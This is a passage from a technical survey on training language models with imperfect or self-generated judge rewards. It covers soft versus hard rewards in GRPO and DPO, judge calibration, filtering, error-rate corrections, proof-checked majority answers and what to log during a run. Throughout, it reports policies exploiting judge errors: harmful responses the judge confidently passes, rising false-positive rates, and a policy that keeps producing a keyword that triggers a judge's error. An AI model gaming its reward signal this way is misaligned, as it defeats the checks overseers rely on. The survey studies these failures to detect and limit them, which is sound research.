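*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and hard rewards from the same judge when using GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful, so Llama was not judging itself. The soft reward was one minus that probability. The hard reward was 1 if the probability was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

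With hard rewards, all eight responses had the same reward in 92% of groups for harmful prompts, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. With soft rewards, this happened in 70–75% of groups. The soft rewards that did differ were much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 early in training, compared with 0.41 for hard rewards.

Soft rewards in GRPO don't fully preserve the judge's uncertainty. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce almost the same advantages as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Differences of 0.01, which may be only noise, therefore affect training about as much as differences of 0.3. Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the updates small when the judge's scores are close together.

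Lee and colleagues checked whether the policy was exploiting the judge by counting *passed harm*, the responses that Jev confidently accepted but a separate classifier labelled unsafe. In the main run with soft rewards, passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. It fell in all 11 runs with Jev's soft rewards, and seven of the declines were statistically significant. It rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs with hard rewards.

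The final policies differed less on HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests. The untrained model complied with 28.7% of the requests. The policies trained with hard rewards complied with 16.3% and 16.7%, and those trained with soft rewards with 4.0% and 15.3%. Soft rewards were clearly better in one pair of runs and only slightly better in the other.

### Confident mistakes remain

Training with soft rewards removed more of the harmful responses that the judge, Jev, could detect than of those it missed. As a result, a growing share of the remaining harmful responses were ones that Jev had confidently accepted.

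Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on average. On one set of responses with human labels, they differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 and 5.6 for two open classifiers. Yet Jev confidently accepted 30 of the 267 harmful responses in that set. Llama-Guard-3, one of the open classifiers, confidently accepted 15 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the two models' errors were independent.

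Stronger judges did not solve the problem. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of responses from the end of training and marked as harmful ten that Jev had confidently accepted. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one of the ten. These may have been borderline cases, since the annotators disagreed about all ten.

Neither softening a label nor averaging removes a bias. Suppose that in the grading example the second answer is better, and the judge gives the first a higher grade only because it is longer. The soft label is then 0.73 for the worse answer. This label pushes the policy toward the worse answer every time, though at the start of training it pushes only 45% as hard as a hard label would.

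Correct labels also lose force when they are soft. What matters is whether the wrong ones lose more. Let e be the share of wrong labels and q the judge's probability for the answer it prefers. At a margin of zero, the total push from wrong labels, divided by the total push from correct ones, is

$$\frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{\text{average of } 2q-1 \text{ on wrong labels}}{\text{average of } 2q-1 \text{ on correct labels}}$$

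The table shows this ratio when 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Judge's probability when right | Judge's probability when wrong | Push from wrong labels, relative to correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Hard label | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 64% |

If the judge is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, soft labels weaken the effects of correct and incorrect labels on training by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. If the judge has low confidence when it is wrong, soft labels remove most of the harm. If it is more confident when it is wrong, as can happen with clearly written but incorrect answers, soft labels do more harm than hard ones.

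### Calibration and how it changes

Soft-label DPO relies on calibration, because the probability sets the margin at which training stops. The probabilities have to be accurate within each kind of pair that the policy can distinguish, such as pairs in which the worse answer is longer, and not only over the whole data set. The earlier judge, for example, was right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 20% of the time on the rest. If it assigned a probability of 0.8 to every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the policy would still learn the wrong order on the last fifth.

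A developer can correct general overconfidence by dividing the judge's log-odds by a constant, chosen to fit a sample of oracle labels. A constant of 5 turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.71. The limits in *Constitutional AI* were a cruder version of this correction. Neither method can move a probability across 0.5, so a confidently reversed verdict becomes less confident but stays reversed.

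Sometimes the probabilities come from verbal grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe systems that convert human ratings, ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", into probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. They object that nothing in the data justifies these numbers, and instead have the reward model learn how large a difference in reward corresponds to each rating. The same objection would apply if software converted a self-judge's verbal grades into hand-picked probabilities.

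Calibration can also deteriorate during training, even if the judge is frozen and its error rates stay the same, because the right soft label depends on the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's answers are correct, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, so the right label for an acceptance is 0.75. The right label falls to 0.43 if only 20% of the policy's answers are correct and rises to 0.92 if 80% are.

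Exploitation makes this worse because the false-positive rate rises as well. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy barely changed, so an acceptance became even weaker evidence that an answer was correct. With pairwise labels, the true probability that one answer is better moves towards 0.5 as the policy's answers become more alike, so a judge that keeps giving 0.9 becomes overconfident.

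Developers therefore need fresh oracle labels on the current policy's answers to keep soft labels calibrated. They need a separate sample for each confidence level or kind of answer they want to check.

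## What can be gained by filtering, correcting or checking the labels?

Soft labels record how uncertain a judge is, but they don't correct the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A developer can also drop uncertain labels, rescale the rewards to account for known error rates, or have some of the labels checked by an outside source. Filtering and rescaling add little information about which answers are right, so they work best on errors that the model doesn't make consistently.

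### Dropping pairs on which two self-scores disagree

A model can rank two answers by a prompted verdict or by its implicit reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that during ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two methods picked different winners in about half of all pairs, as would be expected if both picked at random.

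SCIR has the judge compare each pair of answers four times, using two prompts and both orders, and averages the probabilities. It applies the DPO loss only to pairs on which this average and the implicit reward favour the same answer. A second loss pulls the two scores towards each other when at least one is confident. SCIR decides whether to use each pair separately, whereas CREAM gives all pairs in a round the same weight.

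If the two scores are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, and their errors are independent, the chance that an agreed verdict is right is

$$\frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)}$$

If two scores are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the verdicts they agree on are 84% accurate and cover 58% of the pairs. If one score is no better than chance, keeping only the agreed verdicts doesn't improve accuracy over the other score alone. In ordinary self-rewarding, Mistral-7B's prompted verdicts were close to chance, at about 50% accuracy on RewardBench.

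Three rounds of SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, and training with a separate reward model at 15.9%. The filter wasn't responsible for all of SCIR's gain. In the last round, which started from 18.5%, filtered DPO alone reached 22.7% and the second loss alone reached 22.4%. The average answer also doubled in length, and accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve.

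Checking whether two scores agree can't reveal a mistake that both make. Suppose both rank a longer, worse answer higher in 10% of pairs, and each is right on 70% of the rest, independently of the other. Using one score alone gives 37% wrong labels. Keeping only the pairs on which the scores agree lowers this to 29%, but it keeps all the shared mistakes, which grow from 10% to 16% of the training data.

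Filtering also keeps a larger share of easy pairs than of hard ones. If each score is right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, the filter keeps 82% of the easy pairs but only 52% of the hard ones.

### Uncertainty, memory and one-sided trust

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, look for disagreement within a single network. A classifier predicts ten times whether a pair's label is right, while the software switches off random parts of the network. From the ten probabilities p_t, the software calculates

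$$U = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} H(p_t)$$

where H is the entropy and p̄ the average probability. Training then favours pairs with a low U. If half the predictions are 0.9 and half are 0.1, U is 0.37. If all ten are 0.9, U is zero, even if the classifier is wrong. Ten predictions of 0.5 also give zero, so the method can treat a complete tie as reliable.

The model trained with the filter won 13.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.1% for ordinary DPO. It had also trained for three extra rounds on new pairs, so the difference doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Gains in mathematics were below one point. The method starts from preference data for 61,000 prompts, so it needs more outside labels than a purely self-rewarding method.

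*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's past verdicts to make its current ones more stable. The judge compares two answers eight times, and the software adds the average vote to the average of the labels from earlier passes through the data. For example, a current vote of five to three for A contributes 0.25 for A, but if the past labels average 0.5 for B, B still wins. The software discards a pair only if the two averages cancel exactly.

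Training Qwen3-8B this way raised its average score on five tests of judging from 70.9 to 73.5. Training on human labels gave 72.5, and training on majority votes without memory gave 71.7. Part of the gain came from a small bonus for explanations that resembled the judge's other explanations. Without this bonus, the score was 72.2.

The researchers used human labels to remove pairs that the untrained judge got right in all eight attempts. If the judge gave the same answer all eight times on a remaining pair, that answer was therefore wrong, and the judge's memory would tend to preserve the mistake.

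A developer can also choose to train on only one kind of verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when a model judged its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, its rejections were almost always right but caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers. Learning from rejections alone avoids rewarding wrong answers that the judge accepted, but it leaves about nine in ten wrong answers without a corrective label.

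### Rescaling the rewards

The OlympiadBench judge has a Youden's J of only about 0.1, because it accepts nearly all correct answers and about 90% of wrong ones. If a developer knows a judge's error rates, the *backward correction* can undo their effect on the average reward. Let r be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Its average is the true-positive rate (TPR) for correct answers and the false-positive rate (FPR) for wrong ones. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by J gives

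$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{J} = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid \text{wrong}] = 0$$

The corrected reward is right on average, but individual rewards become noisier as J approaches zero:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{J^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat r \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

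If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.6. The corrected label is then 1.33 for an acceptance and −0.33 for a rejection, with a standard deviation of 0.67 for answers of the same true quality. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1, the corrected labels are 5.5 and −4.5, and the standard deviation is 5.0. Reaching the same precision then takes about 56 times as many samples as at 20%.

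Correcting the rewards before GRPO normalises them has no effect, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. In Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, the corrected advantage is (r_i − r̄)/J. If the developer uses the same error rates for every question, dividing by J scales all the advantages equally, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. The correction can therefore strengthen the average signal but can't change its direction.

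In one test, random label flips caused 30% of wrong answers to be accepted and 40% of correct ones to be rejected. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% without flips. With fewer flips, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% without flips. Some of that gain probably came from stronger updates.

The researchers estimated the error rates of real reward models on 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, after changing numbers in half of the correct answers. One reward model accepted 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain with a real reward model. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the 2% estimate could be too low.

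Smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers also ran GRPO with rescaled rewards and the matching standard deviation, which should leave every advantage unchanged. But with one reward model, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than in the uncorrected run, and with another it was 0.8 points higher.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-rejection rate e. It gives an acceptance a weight of e and a rejection a weight of −(1 − e). These weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so the update lowers the probability of wrong answers without dividing by J.

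Cai and colleagues estimate e during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough to raise the score from 20.4 to 31.2, according to *Checking the Checkers*. With the checkers' natural errors, the gain over uncorrected rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

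Neither correction works well when the judge's error rates depend on the question. Suppose the judge mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect answers on four fifths of the questions, and 80% of each on the rest. J is 0.9 on the first group and −0.6 on the second, with an average of 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 strengthens the signal from both groups, including the second, where it pushes the policy away from correct answers. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the forward correction failed on labels that came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Using separate rates for each question could reverse the sign of the signal in the second group, but estimating them requires outside information about each kind of question.

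### A few clean labels

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a small set of clean labels to estimate label error rates for each response. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with probabilities that varied by response. A small network then learned error rates that made the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses, and they trained a reward model with these rates.

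On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, the corrected reward model had an R² of 0.34 (1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average). R² was 0.10 when the correction assumed a single error rate for all responses, and −0.19 without correction. Better reward models also produced safer policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 for safety on HarmBench when trained with the corrected reward model and 0.67 when trained with the uncorrected one.

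The simulated errors followed another reward model's predictions, a pattern that a similar network may learn easily. A self-judge's mistakes may be less predictable, in which case 5% of the labels might not be enough.

### Proving the majority answer

With majority voting, one check can cover a whole group of answers. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write eight answers, then tries to prove the most common one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, the matching answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. If it fails, a fallback lowers the reward for the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers.

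In the earlier group, 398 appeared five times, the correct answer 408 twice and another wrong answer once, so majority voting favoured 398. If the proof of 398 fails, the fallback gives 408 an advantage of +1.20, 398 an advantage of −0.03 and the other wrong answer an advantage of −2.26. The fallback mainly promotes the runner-up, which in other groups could also be wrong, and it barely penalises the majority answer at the published setting.

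The table shows average scores on nine tests, mostly of mathematics and programming.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or no reward if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or the fallback if it fails | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Proof checking with the fallback matched the answer key to within half a point. The value of the fallback is less certain. Another version rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. By the published formulas, this is the same as ordinary majority voting, yet it scored 28.3 on the first model and 34.2 on the third, well below the majority-vote runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but since the formulas are equivalent, the gap must come from chance or some unreported detail.

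Only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct, mainly because the software that first translates each problem into Lean can mistranslate it. A language model used as a judge reached 75.9%. The method also works only for problems that software can state formally, which rules out essays and advice.

### Choosing what to check

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtain the true answers to selected problems and use the model's own labels for the rest. *Checking the Checkers* reports that true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

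A bought label helps only where the model's label was wrong. If 30 of 100 majority labels are wrong, buying labels for 20 random examples corrects six mistakes on average and leaves 24. Buying labels only for examples the model got wrong would correct 20 and leave ten. In practice, the examples have to be chosen before the correct labels are known, and choosing those with the narrowest votes tends to miss mistakes that the model makes confidently.

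An unreliable check can still help if it adds weight to the answers it confirms without discarding the others. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives answers extra votes when a software tool confirms them. Only 25–39% of the confirmed answers were correct, yet *Checking the Checkers* reports that the weighted votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding unconfirmed answers made results worse. For example, suppose 408 has four votes, 398 has one, and the tool wrongly confirms only 398. Discarding the unconfirmed answers makes 398 the label, but if confirmation triples a vote, 408 still wins four to three.

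Exploitable errors require more frequent checks. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an oracle at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into slower learning, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the keyword that triggered the error.

### What the benefits cost

| Method | Outside information or extra work | Best reported result | Errors in the test |
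|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two self-scores | Four short judge calls and the implicit reward for each pair | Win rate up from 10.8% to 24.9% | The model's own |
| Uncertainty within a classifier | Preference data for 61,000 prompts; ten predictions per pair | Win rate of 13.0%, against 9.1% for DPO | A reward model's own |
| Memory of past verdicts | Eight verdicts per pair; human labels to select the pairs | Judging score up from 70.9 to 73.5 | The judge's own |
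| Backward correction | About 1,500 labelled problems | Up to 6.7 points with real reward models | Random flips; reward models' own |
| Forward correction | A recheck of about 10% of rejections | 31.2, against 20.4 uncorrected | False rejections due to format |
| Clean labels for a reward model | 5% of the labels | R² of 0.34, against −0.19 | Simulated, varying by response |
| Proof of the majority answer | One proof attempt per group of eight | Within half a point of an answer key | Wrong majorities |
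| Targeted labels | Answers to 20% of the problems | Prevented collapse | Wrong majorities |

The results use different measures, so the table can't rank the methods. Backward correction and targeted labeling both need outside labels for about 20% of the problems. The correction uses them to estimate two error rates, while targeted labeling uses them to replace individual wrong labels. Replacing labels should help more if a self-judge repeats its mistakes on the same questions, but no experiment here compares the two methods directly.

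Rechecking only some verdicts can also save computation. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that sends only a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. The method gained 2.6–2.8 points and took 6% more time per step. Another combination of rules and a language model gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. Both methods mainly correct false rejections. A self-judge more often makes false acceptances, so the equivalent for self-training would be to recheck the answers that the judge accepts.

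Sampling more answers is a poor substitute for checking the labels. Rad and colleagues' theory suggests that enough training could make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether sampling more answers per prompt would make up for them, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Even much more computation did not close the gap in accuracy between training with and without the errors.

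### What to log during a run

*Checking the Checkers* recommends recording an oracle's reward alongside the training reward, and measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. A self-judge can get worse within a few rounds, so it needs testing at every checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts kept out of training.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Training reward and oracle score | The reward rises while the oracle score stalls or falls |
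| Agreement between self-judge and oracle | It falls from one checkpoint to the next |
| False-positive rate | It rises, which suggests that the policy has found an exploitable error |
| True-positive rate | It falls, perhaps because the judge rejects a new format or method |
| Response length | It keeps rising or falling without a better oracle score |
| Different answers per prompt, and success within several attempts | Either falls while accuracy on a single attempt holds steady |
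| Share of groups with equal rewards | It rises, so fewer prompts produce an update |
| Share of verdicts the software can't read | It rises, so default scores may be replacing real ones |

Empty answers and stock opening phrases are useful extra tests of a judge, because a sound judge should reject them all. The survey advises against using entropy as a sign of a healthy run.

The number of oracle labels limits how small a change these tests can detect. If a policy is right 60% of the time, 200 fresh answers include about 80 wrong ones. A false-positive rate near 30% then has to change by about 14 points between two checkpoints before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller change requires more labels or a trend over several checkpoints. A developer who uses the oracle scores to choose the best checkpoint also needs a separate sample to measure its quality, because the highest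 of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.
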